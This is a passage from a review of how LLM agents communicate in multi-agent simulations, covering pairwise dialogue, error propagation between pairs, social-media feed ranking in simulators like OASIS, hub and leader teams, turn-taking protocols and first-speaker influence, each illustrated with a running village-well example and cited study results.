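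Agents also influenced how their partners wrote. A judge model scored eight traits, and Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Its partners made more such comments than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Qwen 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite had a similar effect on their partners' flattery. The agents also answered a questionnaire about the topic after each turn, and their opinions followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral answers, GPT agents told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

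Luo and Laban found a similar inequality in advice conversations. They compared each client's messages with those from other conversations and checked whether the closest match came from a client with the same persona. With GPT-4o mini playing the client under the same instructions, the personas matched 96% of the time when the adviser also ran on GPT-4o mini, but only 50% of the time when the adviser ran on DeepSeek.

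The description of a simulation should therefore include the choice of partner, even if only one agent is under study. If all five villagers run on one model, every private conversation is self-play, and some of the agreement between Ines and Karl may come from the model's tendencies rather than from anything about the well.

Anthropic found a much narrower attractor when it gave the agents no task. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes connecting two copies of the model and giving them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other lavishly, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times on average, and one transcript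 contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it didn't intentionally train for it. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the person who set up such conversations describes the same sequence.

Ko and Geiping apply the figure of more than 90% to the whole progression from philosophy to symbols. Anthropic reports 90–100% only for the opening discussions of consciousness, and writes that "most" interactions reached the later themes. The final state was rarer when Claude had a task or a role, but it still appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated tests.

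The stopping rule also had a large effect. When either copy could end the conversation, it ended after about seven turns, typically after the copies had discussed philosophy and thanked each other but before they expressed bliss. A designer who read only these shorter transcripts would not know what the next 23 turns might contain.

The cause is unclear. Ko and Geiping discuss one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's enthusiasm, so a small tendency grows with every turn. Where the conversations end up also varies between models. Mythos Preview's conversations with itself most often centred on uncertainty (50%), according to *Section 7* of the same outside summary, and loops about ending replaced the bliss.

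### Errors that travel between pairs

In a population of agents, a mistake made in one conversation can affect later ones. If Karl wrongly tells Dora that Felix wants to close the well, the program may save this in Dora's memory and retrieve it when she talks to Wim. Wim then hears the same false report, and Felix has had no chance to deny it.

In *Cohesive Conversations*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) found many such errors in a one-day log of 290 dialogues between 25 agents in the simulated town Generative Agents. Individual dialogues often looked fine, and the errors appeared only when the team compared them. Eddy, a music student, changed his account of the composition he was working on and repeated phrases from people he had just met. Jennifer told John that she wasn't interested in politics, but John later told Giorgio that she was running for mayor. The word "collaboration" spread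 from pair to pair, and by the end of the day every agent was collaborating with another.

Chu and colleagues added a check between writing a message and delivering it:

1. *Screening* looks for three kinds of trouble. A search finds earlier messages that are too similar. For contradictions, a model reduces past dialogues and the new message to short facts, such as "Giorgio, working on, mathematical patterns", and another model compares them. If the message names an absent agent, a model rates from 1 to 10 how likely the claim is to be invented.
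2. *Diagnosis* gives a model the suspicious message and the relevant old dialogues, and asks how serious the problem is. For a claim about an absent agent, the model receives that agent's details and judges whether the agent would agree.
3. *Regeneration* adds the criticism to the original prompt and asks for a new message. The program repeats the process until no criticism remains or it reaches a set number of rounds.

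The team compared this with the original log and with a simpler method that writes three candidates and picks the best. GPT-4 scored the dialogues out of 10, and any dialogue that scored below 8 counted as an "error".

| | Original | Best of three | Screening, diagnosis and regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with factual errors | 24.5% | 25.5% | 19.0% |
| Dialogues with inconsistencies | 37.2% | 39.7% | 32.4% |
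| Average number of turns (limit 16) | 9.6 | 15.5 | 10.3 |

Choosing the best of three messages didn't reduce errors and made most conversations run almost to the limit. The full check helped modestly, though two human annotators who read the last tenth of the dialogues saw a larger improvement in factual accuracy, from 6.9 to 8.57 out of 10. Up to 44% fewer dialogues mentioned collaboration.

Chu and colleagues rewrote each dialogue separately and left the agents' memories as they were in the original log. This made the comparison fair, but corrected messages could not improve later conversations. The experiment therefore shows that the check can repair single dialogues, but not how well it would stop an error from spreading. The error rates are out of date because all the agents ran on GPT-3.5, but errors can still pass from one pair to the next in any harness that saves conversations to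 memory.

### Who meets whom

Errors and news spread only through conversations, so a designer also needs a rule for pairing agents. The simplest is a random draw, as in the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues. It gives everyone the same chance of meeting everyone else, and the designer can calculate how quickly news should spread. With five villagers, two pairs can talk in each round and one villager sits out. If everyone who knows about the pump tells their partner, the news takes just over four rounds on average to reach the whole village. The minimum is three.

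Pairing agents by proximity suits a simulated town, where two agents can talk when they come close to each other. Their daily routines then determine most of the pairs. If Ines and Karl both buy bread at eight, they will meet every morning, while Wim, who works at the far end of the village, may hear about the pump days later. This is more realistic than pairing agents at random, but the topology depends on schedules and the map, so changing either can change who hears what.

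The third rule lets the agents choose their partners. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) put ten agents at a virtual cocktail party for 30 rounds. In each round, agents sent invitations, accepted or rejected the ones they received, and talked in pairs until one of the two left. None of the agents had an assigned role or relationship.

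The agents increasingly returned to familiar partners as the party went on, with different agents making up a smaller share of those they invited and those they talked to. Pairs that met more than five times also moved away from the usual topics, while the conversations of other pairs became more alike. Lai and colleagues used Claude 2.1 and got consistent results with Claude 3 Opus, though both models are now old and the party had only ten agents.

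Invitations thus lead villagers to form friendships and small circles without being told to, which is useful if the simulation is about friendship. But they are a poor way to spread the news about the pump, because each villager may prefer to talk to the same neighbour again and the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will invite Wim.

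## One-to-many: announcements, feeds and hubs

To make sure Wim hears about the pump, Ines can tell the whole village at once instead of waiting for an invitation. Researchers use "one-to-many" for at least three ways of doing this. An announcement enters every other agent's history, and no one is allowed to reply. A post enters a feed, where a ranking rule determines who sees it. A hub agent writes to all the others and then collects their many-to-one replies.

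### Announcements

The program can confirm that it delivered an announcement, but the sender learns nothing about its readers. Ines can't tell whether Karl believed her unless she later sees him act on the news.

An agent may receive a message and not change its mind. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, using agents whose opinions on remote work were scored from −1 to +1. One agent wrote a post, the program showed it to that agent's connections, and each of them returned an updated opinion but could not reply. When the sender and the reader were at opposite ends of the scale, the reader changed its opinion in 8–24% of cases, depending on the model. Readers on the other side of the issue moved further from the sender in 27–40% of cases. Adding a sentence that dismissed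 anyone who disagreed cut the share of opponents who moved towards the sender from 53% to 27%. A fact about a pump should meet less resistance than an opinion, although the villagers start with a rival explanation.

Announcements can also be redundant. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that when a document changes, every framework its author examined puts the whole new version into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. If Ines corrects one price in a ten-page repair plan, four villagers receive all ten pages again. Sending only the correction would use fewer tokens, but a villager whose history no longer contains the plan couldn't make sense of it.

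### How a feed works

When an agent posts to a feed, the program stores the post, scores it for each possible reader and shows it to those for whom it ranks high enough. Those readers can like, comment on, repost or ignore it. The author can learn about the reactions but not about the readers who did nothing. In the simulator OASIS, the stored record of a post counts likes and dislikes but not views, so it can't be used to tell whether a post without reactions was ignored or never seen.

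Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built this simulator to imitate X or Reddit with up to a million agents. It works as follows:

1. A time engine decides which agents are active. Each agent has 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, and a step usually represents three minutes.
2. A recommender ranks the posts and saves a list of the best ones for each agent.
3. When an agent refreshes its feed, the program draws a random sample from that list and puts it in the prompt, along with the numbers of likes and comments.
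4. The model writes a reason and selects from up to 21 actions, including doing nothing.
5. The program records the results in a database, so a new post, like or follow can affect later feeds.

In the X version, the program ranks posts from accounts that an agent follows by their likes. It scores posts from strangers with the formula

score = R × F × S.

S measures how similar the post is to the reader's profile and recent posts. R measures recency and equals ln((271.8 − age)/100), which is 1 for a new post and falls to 0 at an age of 171.8 time units. F depends on the author's follower count and equals the larger of 1 and log₁₀₀₀(followers + 1), so the first thousand followers don't raise the score, but a million double it. If Ines, who has 100 followers, posts about the pump at the same time as a celebrity with a million followers posts about the weather, the weather post will rank higher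 in Wim's feed unless the pump post is twice as similar to his profile and recent posts.

The Reddit version uses the same ranking for everybody:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀)/45,000.

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Among posts with more upvotes than downvotes, a lead ten times as large raises the score as much as being posted 12.5 hours later. The first vote matters far more than any later one because the sign function multiplies the time term by 1, 0 or −1. For a post written in August 2024, the time term is about 13,000, so a post with one upvote scores about 13,000, a post with no votes scores 0, and a post with one downvote scores about −13,000.

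The largest OASIS run had 196 agents with many followers and a million ordinary ones. It covered 60 steps and took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, OASIS reaches this size partly because not every action calls a model and not all agents are active at once. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of becoming active at any step, so about 55% of these agents would never have acted.

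### What the feed does to a group

When Yang and colleagues removed the recommender, most posts stopped spreading early, typically after one popular agent had reached its own followers. Posts on some entertainment topics kept spreading because the fans already followed one another closely. With the recommender, the team replayed 198 real cases, and the normalized error against the real course of events was about 30%. The simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones.

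Agents also followed early votes. In one experiment, comments started with one like, one dislike or neither. After an initial like, the final scores resembled those from an earlier study of people. People tended to correct an initial dislike, whereas agents added more dislikes or held back likes. In a second experiment, the posts made false claims. With 100 agents, the first vote made no difference, but with 10,000, posts that began with a dislike drew stronger disagreement in the comments. The ranking formula may have contributed, since a single dislike also changes who sees a post.

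The agents' opinions became more extreme over time. They repeatedly advised a successful novelist on whether to risk writing a more ambitious book. Their prompts assigned them cautious views at the start, and GPT-4o-mini judged their later advice more cautious than their first answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feed.

In the million-agent run, the same popular agent posted four true news stories and a false version of each. On all four topics, there were more posts related to the false version than to the true one. But the team identified related posts by their shared vocabulary, so a post debunking a false story could count towards that story's influence.

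### Later simulators

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used OASIS to test how much a post's position matters. They gave agents feeds of 40 real posts at each of 20 steps and varied how news appeared in the feeds. The final analysis covered 13,835 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and excluded agents that never acted. The table gives estimated likes, comments, reposts and follows in response to news.

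| Change to the feed | News actions per step | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| The same two under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| The same two in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Moving two posts to the top of the feed had about seven times the effect of adding them at random, and more than four times the effect of doubling their number. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, partly because they stop scrolling. These agents, however, received all 40 posts in a single prompt, so the effect must come from how the model treats the order of a text. Li and colleagues compared only the effect of adding posts with a study of people, and found effects in the same direction. The effect of position still needs to be compared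 with human behavior.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared networks of 100 agents with and without recommendations to isolate their effect on polarization, which they defined as the variance of opinions. Some recommendations created permanent new connections between agents, and others showed single posts to strangers. After 200 steps, polarization was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. But agents with recommendations also read more posts. Among runs with equal numbers of posts read, the difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes reduced polarization again, perhaps because they brought opponents together. Unlike real users, the agents had no memory and read everything the program recommended.

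Other successors aimed at wider use or greater size. AgentSociety places more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city, and YuLan-OneSim handles up to 100,000 and writes the code for a scenario from a description in ordinary language. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger network. The best-connected 20% of its agents are influencers, and in each round 1% of these influencers address their followers about a statement such as "The Earth is flat".

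The influencers could not move the population to any opinion they liked. When half of the influencers agreed that the Earth was flat and the other half were neutral, the population still moved towards disagreement. When they were split the same way on the claim that AI would cause mass unemployment, the population moved towards agreement. The followers' existing views, which came from the language model, strongly influenced the outcome.

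Simulating a billion agents was feasible only because a small neural network, trained on the language model's decisions, replaced most calls to it. The network predicted an agent's new opinion, so most of these broadcasts probably contained no text. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar paths whether the small network made none, some or all of the decisions. Five runs with the full population differed by less than 0.01%, but this is because the results average over so many agents, and it isn't evidence that they apply to people.

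Moltbook, a real social network on which only AI agents post, opened in January 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days. About 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, and in about 86% of conversations no reply received a reply of its own. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

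*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found comments on 81% of Moltbook posts up to 8 February. But attention was very unequal, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). Moltbook therefore allows many-to-many conversation but works mostly as a one-to-many medium. The exact figures are uncertain because the data miss some deeper replies. For a similar reason, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) treats its measure of mutual exchange as a lower bound.

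### Hubs

A hub works in rounds. It sends a question or instruction to all the other agents, waits for their answers, combines them and sends out a decision. It learns more about the other agents than an announcer does because they all reply, but it learns only what they include in their answers.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the maximum number of messages in a hub's prompt as ⌊W/m⌋, where W is the number of tokens the hub can read and m is the length of each message in tokens. With 100,000 tokens and reports of 500 tokens each, a hub can handle 200 agents, or fewer if it also keeps reports from earlier rounds. A tree in which 200 intermediate agents each summarize 200 reports lets the hub cover 40,000 agents, but the extra round of summaries may omit important details.

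As in Leavitt's wheel, a hub's mistakes can reach everyone. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) traced failures in four kinds of hub-led systems, including ones for research and programming. It attributed only 32.4% of them to the workers and most of the rest to the hub. This is partly a matter of opportunity, because the hub divides up the whole task and each worker does only one piece. (Hubs can also contain the errors of others, which matters for the designer's control.)

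*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 1,702 records with a coordination failure, of which 1,379 involved a moderator or hierarchy. In 348 records, the moderator or supervisor did not ask the right follow-up questions or otherwise keep the agents on unresolved points. In 219, the final step produced a wrong answer although the agents had supplied useful signals. In the largest group, 856 records, the discussion kept changing direction, and the hub may not have been to blame for all of those.

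Some mistakes arise because a hub writes instructions that don't account for what the worker knows. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) describes prompts that look clean but lack the background a worker needs. In one type of error, the instruction to read a file is inside that same file.

### Teams with and without a leader

In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better with a hub than with no communication or with an ordered discussion. In the teams with a hub, a leader broadcast a message, waited for every follower to respond and then made its own plan. In the ordered discussion, each agent in turn broadcast a message to all the others. The paper calls this a "chain", but unlike in Leavitt's chain, every agent could read every message.

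The main task was MA-Crafter, a game in which agents gather resources and make tools. Wood is worth 1 point and needs one agent. Coal is worth 25 and needs two agents with wooden pickaxes. A diamond is worth 80 and needs three agents with iron pickaxes, who must stand next to it and collect it at the same moment. A game ended after a set number of steps or a set amount of time, so talking left less time for playing. The table gives average scores over five games, with standard deviations.

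| Team | No communication | Speaking in order | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × GPT-5.4-mini | 146.8 ± 141.6 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 39.4 ± 24.3 |
| 3 × Llama Scout | 30.4 ± 8.0 | 18.4 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 6.6 |
| 3 × GPT-5.4 | 809.0 ± 405.8 | 181.6 ± 84.5 | 266.8 ± 174.1 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4-mini | 86.8 ± 34.5 | 27.4 ± 6.1 | 141.8 ± 89.2 |
| 6 × Llama Scout | 32.6 ± 8.0 | 19.8 ± 11.9 | 50.8 ± 6.5 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4 | 691.4 ± 303.5 | 34.6 ± 14.8 | 230.4 ± 167.0 |

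Teams of three always scored highest when they didn't communicate. In teams of six, a leader helped the two weaker models, though GPT-5.4-mini's scores varied so much that its gain may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 lost about two thirds of its score under a leader. Speaking in order gave the lowest average in every row.

The talking agents cooperated better than their low scores suggest. For every attempt to collect something, the researchers measured how far the agents fell short of the requirements, from 0 (all met) to 1. With six GPT-5.4 agents, the shortfall in tools and other prerequisites was 0.17 without communication, 0.06 with a leader and 0.00 when the agents spoke in order. The shortfall in being at the right place was 0.47, 0.43 and 0.25 respectively. But the silent team completed 68 steps on average, the led team 46 and the team that spoke in order 21. Valuable resources need tools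 that take time to make, so teams whose games end early miss the most profitable part.

A leader could also make cooperation worse. With three GPT-5.4-mini agents, the shortfall in prerequisites rose from 0.23 to 0.57 because the leader assigned tasks the workers had no tools for, and the workers tried them anyway.

In the second task, CUBE, agents pushed nine blocks to one side of a grid, and heavier blocks needed up to three agents at once. The results for teams of six reversed the earlier pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 6 with a leader and 1 in the other two arrangements, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0 with a leader and 3 otherwise. Yang and colleagues give no measure of variation for these scores, so they are weak evidence either way.

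Another study, *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), found a large benefit from hierarchy. Teams with a hierarchy designed by a human expert succeeded in 53.1% of cases, compared with 6.9–13.5% for four other methods. When a language model designed the hierarchy without a second model to criticize it, success fell to 35.2%, and failures in assigning tasks rose from 8.4% to 29.6%. Leadership seems to help when the work needs dividing and the leader can divide it well. It does more harm than good when capable agents can plan for themselves and time is short.

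### Where the pump can get lost

The village's decision is what psychologists call a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines this as a task in which all members share some facts, each also has facts of its own, and the group succeeds only by combining them. The shared facts, like the dry summer, point to a plausible but inferior choice. According to *Consilience* (2026), human groups talk much more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows, and groups of language models repeat many of these failures.

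Even if Ines makes an announcement before the villagers vote, the fact about the pump may not affect the result. The model may write a general appeal for the well and leave out the pump. The program may cut her message from a villager's history before the vote. Or Dora may read about the pump and still decide that rain will solve the problem.

Now suppose Karl, who knows only about the dry summer, is the hub. He resembles the "blind" manager in *Flag Game* (2026), where agents see different parts of a hidden flag and the manager reads their reports but never sees any of the flag. The manager's decision then enters the memory of all the observers. In the village, the news about the pump has to survive several steps:

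1. *Karl asks.* If his question is whether the dry summer has lowered the water, Ines can answer truthfully without mentioning the pump.
2. *Ines answers.* She may send only her vote, or say that the well "needs work".
3. *Karl reads the answers.* Three villagers blame the weather, so he may treat the pump as a minority opinion instead of a fact.
4. *Karl writes his summary.* "The pump is broken" may become "one villager is worried about the equipment".
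5. *The others read the summary.* Dora has never seen Ines's message, so she can't notice what is missing from Karl's.

If each of the first four steps had a 90% chance of preserving the fact, the fact would reach the other villagers in 66% of runs. A lost fact is hard to recover because only Karl has read all the answers.

Two changes would help. Karl could ask each villager for anything the others may not know, and the program could forward the answers word for word along with his summary. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) supports the second change. In its tests with four agents, all four reached the right answer when they received forwarded facts, but an argument could mislead even an agent that had every fact.

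The same study let identical agents create their own hubs. Each agent could read one message or give that right to another agent, and in about a third of the runs one agent collected enough rights to read everything. The group used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, twice as many as with a hub that the designer had set up, because the agents negotiated over the transfers and waited for the hub. Making Ines the hub from the start would use fewer tokens, but the designer would have to know in advance that she has the fact that matters.

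## Many-to-many: group conversation and who speaks next

When Dora joins Ines and Karl, the program has to decide three things that were automatic with two agents. It has to choose who speaks next, because two agents could now answer each message. It has to establish whom a message is for, because "Are you sure?" could now be meant for either of two agents. It also has to decide when the conversation is over. A conversation between two agents ends when one leaves, but a meeting of three can continue without Karl, and it can continue after everyone has run out of things to say.

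### Six ways to choose a speaker

Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, describe a system that runs social experiments on agents with little human help. A researcher enters a situation, such as a bail hearing or an auction, and the system proposes hypotheses, writes the agents' prompts, runs the conversations and analyses the results. Two agents can only alternate, but three can speak in six different orders, four in 24 and five in 120, and many real conversations have no fixed order at all. The system therefore has a menu of six protocols, from which a language model selects one for each situation:

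1. *Ordered*: the agents speak in a fixed sequence, which repeats until the end.
2. *Random*: the program draws each speaker at random, but nobody speaks twice in a row.
3. *Central-ordered*: a central agent, such as an auctioneer, takes every other turn, and the others fill the turns in between in a fixed sequence.
4. *Central-random*: the central agent again takes every other turn, and the program draws the others at random.
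5. *Coordinator-before*: a separate model reads the transcript after each message and names the next speaker.
6. *Coordinator-after*: all the agents draft a reply, and only the coordinator sees the drafts. It picks one for the transcript, and the program deletes the rest.

The agents don't know that the coordinator exists, and it can't give anyone two turns in a row.

The choice of protocol affects when the village hears about the pump. With a fixed order, the designer knows when Ines will speak. With random turns, there is a 25% chance that she says nothing in the first five turns and a 6% chance that she says nothing in the first ten. If Karl is the central agent in a meeting of 20 messages, he writes ten of them and each of the others writes two or three. He talks the most, as a hub would, but he doesn't control what the others learn because everyone reads the whole transcript.

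The two coordinator protocols differ in what the coordinator sees when it chooses a speaker. In the first, it chooses before anyone writes, so it sees only what the villagers have already said. If they have been talking about the weather, it has no reason to call on Ines. In the second, every agent writes a draft and the coordinator chooses among them, so it can see that Ines's draft mentions a broken pump. This is the only protocol in which something an agent hasn't yet said can affect who speaks next. It also uses the most model calls of the six, because the program calls every agent for each message. And if the coordinator picks Felix's draft about the rain, Ines's draft is discarded, and the model may not mention the pump when it writes her next one.

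The system can produce orderly group behaviour. In 343 simulated auctions with an auctioneer and three bidders, the final price rose by 91 cents for every extra dollar in the second-highest budget, close to what auction theory predicts. But Manning and colleagues didn't run the same situation under different protocols, so it's unclear how much such results depend on the choice of protocol. They suggest studying the structure of the interaction in future experiments.

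### Agents that ask for the floor

Agents can bid for the next turn, although they can't race to start talking as people do. Before each turn, every agent states how much it wants to speak, and the highest bid wins. In *Who speaks next?*, Nonomura and Mori (2025) credit this idea to Werewolf Arena, a test in which models play the game Werewolf. Werewolf Arena's developers objected that when a model picks the speakers, as in AutoGen, the individual agents have no autonomy.

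Nonomura and Mori tested whether agents would converse better under the 1974 turn-taking rules. They used Murder Mystery, a role-playing game in which players exchange clues to find the murderer among them. In an earlier program for this game, a detective put the same questions to five suspects and then read all five answers. Its developer called this "one-to-many" and couldn't build the "many-to-many" version because the conversation would not fit in the prompt.

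Their own system, Murder Mystery Agents, chooses each speaker as follows:

1. Every agent writes a private thought, chooses "speak" or "listen", and rates the importance of speaking from 0 to 9.
2. A model checks whether the last message requires a response from a particular agent, as a question does. If so, that agent speaks, and its prompt includes the kind of response that is due.
3. Otherwise, the turn goes to the agent with the highest rating among those that chose "speak". The program breaks ties at random.
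4. If every agent chose "listen", the previous speaker continues.

The last three steps are the three rules from 1974 in their original order. Conversation analysts call a question and its answer an *adjacency pair*, and step 2 checks for the first half of such a pair.

Four agents played former members of a college tennis club who meet again on an island. The experiment covered only the discussion phase of the game and ran 50 ten-turn conversations under each of three rules. GPT-4o wrote the messages and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the private thoughts. GPT-4 then counted the messages that caused a breakdown in the conversation, for instance by ignoring a question or abruptly changing the subject. Three experienced players awarded points for clues shared and conclusions drawn.

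| Rule | Breakdowns in ten turns | Average points from people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone speaks once per round, in random order | Spread from 1 to 8 | 5.89 |
| Bids only | Spread from 1 to 8 | 4.61 |
| Bids, but an agent must answer when asked | Mostly around 1 | 7.45 |

Bidding worked clearly better when combined with the duty to answer. The combination's advantage over equal turns is less certain. It reduced breakdowns, but the differences in points and in GPT-4's coherence ratings could be due to chance.

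The transcripts show why bids alone worked badly. In one, a character named Kozue asked a question and then took the next four turns as well, asking more questions that nobody had a chance to answer. When the characters had equal turns, three in a row questioned a fourth, Takeshi, before he could reply, but he was guaranteed a turn.

The agents also used only 7, 8 and 9 on the rating scale. Kozue, who had a secret connected with the murder, gave herself a 9 half the time, while Masato, who knew little about it, did so 12% of the time. In the 500 thoughts that Nonomura and Mori analysed, the agents never all chose to listen on the same turn, so step 4 was never used. The experiment supports the duty to answer but provides no evidence about the rule that lets a speaker continue.

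Despite the duty to answer, agents still ignored about 40 questions in the 500 turns played under the full set of rules. Ignoring some of them looks like good play. When somebody asked Yukiko about a lipstick that her instructions told her to keep secret, she started talking about rings. The duty to answer may also keep agents on one subject for too long. One low-scoring group spent six of its ten turns on the lipstick and never got to other important clues. Nonomura and Mori didn't measure whether the agents identified the murderer, so we don't know whether the better conversations solved more cases.

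### Knowing when to stay silent

Bidding works only if agents can judge when they should speak. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested this judgment on conversations between people. Groups of two to four chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes about a research topic or a trip plan. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that would have helped them, such as the price of a hotel. For each message, every group member marked the best turn to insert it and the range of acceptable turns. This produced 384 messages for 35 conversations.

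Fifteen models then read the conversations one turn at a time and chose after each turn whether to insert the message, which they couldn't retract. On average, they inserted it at a turn that somebody had marked as best 19.0% of the time. They inserted it before anyone would have found it acceptable in 46.4% of cases and too late in 1.0%. People who had not taken part in the conversations chose a best turn 23.7% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

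The models chose a best turn 19.0% of the time without seeing later turns, 22.4% when they could see the next five, and 57.8% when they could read the whole conversation first. Their written reasoning suggests why they did poorly without hindsight. In 92.8% of cases, the only argument for speaking was that the message was relevant, and in 0.14% the reasoning considered whether a better moment might come. The same habit could explain the high bids in Murder Mystery Agents, because an agent that speaks whenever it has something relevant to contribute will bid high on almost every turn.

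Training can instead make models speak too rarely. *When2Speak* (2026) is a collection of group conversations for teaching models when to take part. After training on it, four models with 4 to 70 billion parameters spoke at less than 1% of the turns when they should have stayed silent, but they also missed 74–79% of the turns when they should have spoken. One likely reason is that silence is the right choice at most turns in a group, so a model can be right most of the time by hardly ever speaking.

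Most such tests assume that the participants are cooperating. According to *Beyond What to Say* (2026), silence in such tests means that an agent has nothing useful to contribute. But a werewolf may stay silent to avoid suspicion, or speak up because silence would look suspicious. The same paper describes *Time to Talk*, a system in which a scheduler decides whether to speak and a generator writes the message. This division should suit simulations well, since a designer can make Wim more talkative without changing his opinions.

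### All at once or in turn

The agents can also all write at the same time. *Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of discussion between GPT-4o agents. In *simultaneous* talk, every agent writes without seeing the other messages from the same round. In *ordered* and *random* talk, agents speak one at a time and can read the earlier messages from that round. In *selective point-to-point* talk, each agent decides whether to speak and to whom.

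The agents had two tasks. In the first, five agents each had one part of an intensive-care patient's record, such as the medications or the social history. Together they had to predict whether the patient had died in hospital, moved to a care facility, gone home with medical support or gone home without it. In the second, each agent had one piece of evidence about a factual claim. Only a few agents had relevant evidence, and they had to persuade the rest.

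The table covers the runs in which each agent kept its own summary of the discussion and the full text of the latest round. The token counts include everything the agents read and wrote for one case.

| Kind of talk | Patient records: accuracy | Tokens | Fact-checking: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 46.2% | 67,968 | 81.4% | 26,854 |
| Ordered | 59.8% | 18,103 | 84.4% | 17,673 |
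| Random | 46.7% | 23,773 | 77.9% | 16,026 |
| Selective point-to-point | 50.8% | 406,830 | 86.4% | 36,210 |

Selective talk was the most accurate by a small margin at fact-checking, where a few agents had all the useful evidence. But on the patient records, agents using it needed almost ten rounds on average, compared with 1.6 for ordered talk, and used 22 times as many tokens.

Ordered talk was 13 percentage points more accurate than random talk on the patient records, which is surprising because agents in both can build on what others have just said. The particular order must have mattered, unless the gap is due to chance. Perhaps it let the best-informed agent speak early. The agent with the summary of the hospital stay scored 60.8% on its own, while each of the other four scored between 34% and 41%. None of the nine discussion methods in the study beat that agent working alone.

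When simultaneous messages repeat or contradict each other, the agents need another round to resolve this. On the patient records, simultaneous discussions lasted 4.4 rounds. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, calls this problem "response pile-up". He is writing about agents that advise nuclear power plant operators. In that setting, a slow agent may also answer a question the others have already settled.

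A good record of the discussion can make up for some of this loss. Agents talking simultaneously got 49.3% of the fact-checks right when they kept only the text of the latest round, and 81.4% when they kept their own summaries instead. When an instructor agent chose the speakers, wrote one summary for everybody and made the final decision, accuracy reached 86.9%, using only 2,601 tokens. On the patient records, however, the accuracy of simultaneous talk stayed at 46.2% even with an instructor.

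Simultaneous talk also has the advantage that no agent's opening statement can influence another's, whereas when agents take turns, only the first speaker's opening statement is independent.

### The advantage of speaking first

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much influence the first speaker has. Each debate had three agents, two running on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. They discussed a multiple-choice question for four rounds, speaking in a fixed order, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the result. The stronger agent spoke either first or last. The experiment covered ten pairs of models and 798 questions, mostly in science and mathematics.

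To measure influence, the researchers also had each model answer every question alone. They then looked at the questions where these answers differed and the debate ended with one of them. The group chose the stronger model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when its agent spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%, because order can matter only where the models disagree, and the stronger model isn't always right. Both orders beat the stronger model working alone, which scored 62.3%.

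When the stronger agent spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence, and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Making the other two agents more agreeable as well increased its influence further, but accuracy fell again. The weaker agents evidently contributed to accuracy, but could do so only if they sometimes held to their own views.

Speaking first in a conversation is different from being listed first in a prompt, because the first message also shapes what later speakers write. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that changed only the order in which a prompt listed agents' independently written opinions, and the later opinions had more influence.

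The effect may fade when the agents have firm positions. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents took more right-leaning positions early on if the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones if the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. The researchers then let the neutral agent open the remaining debates.

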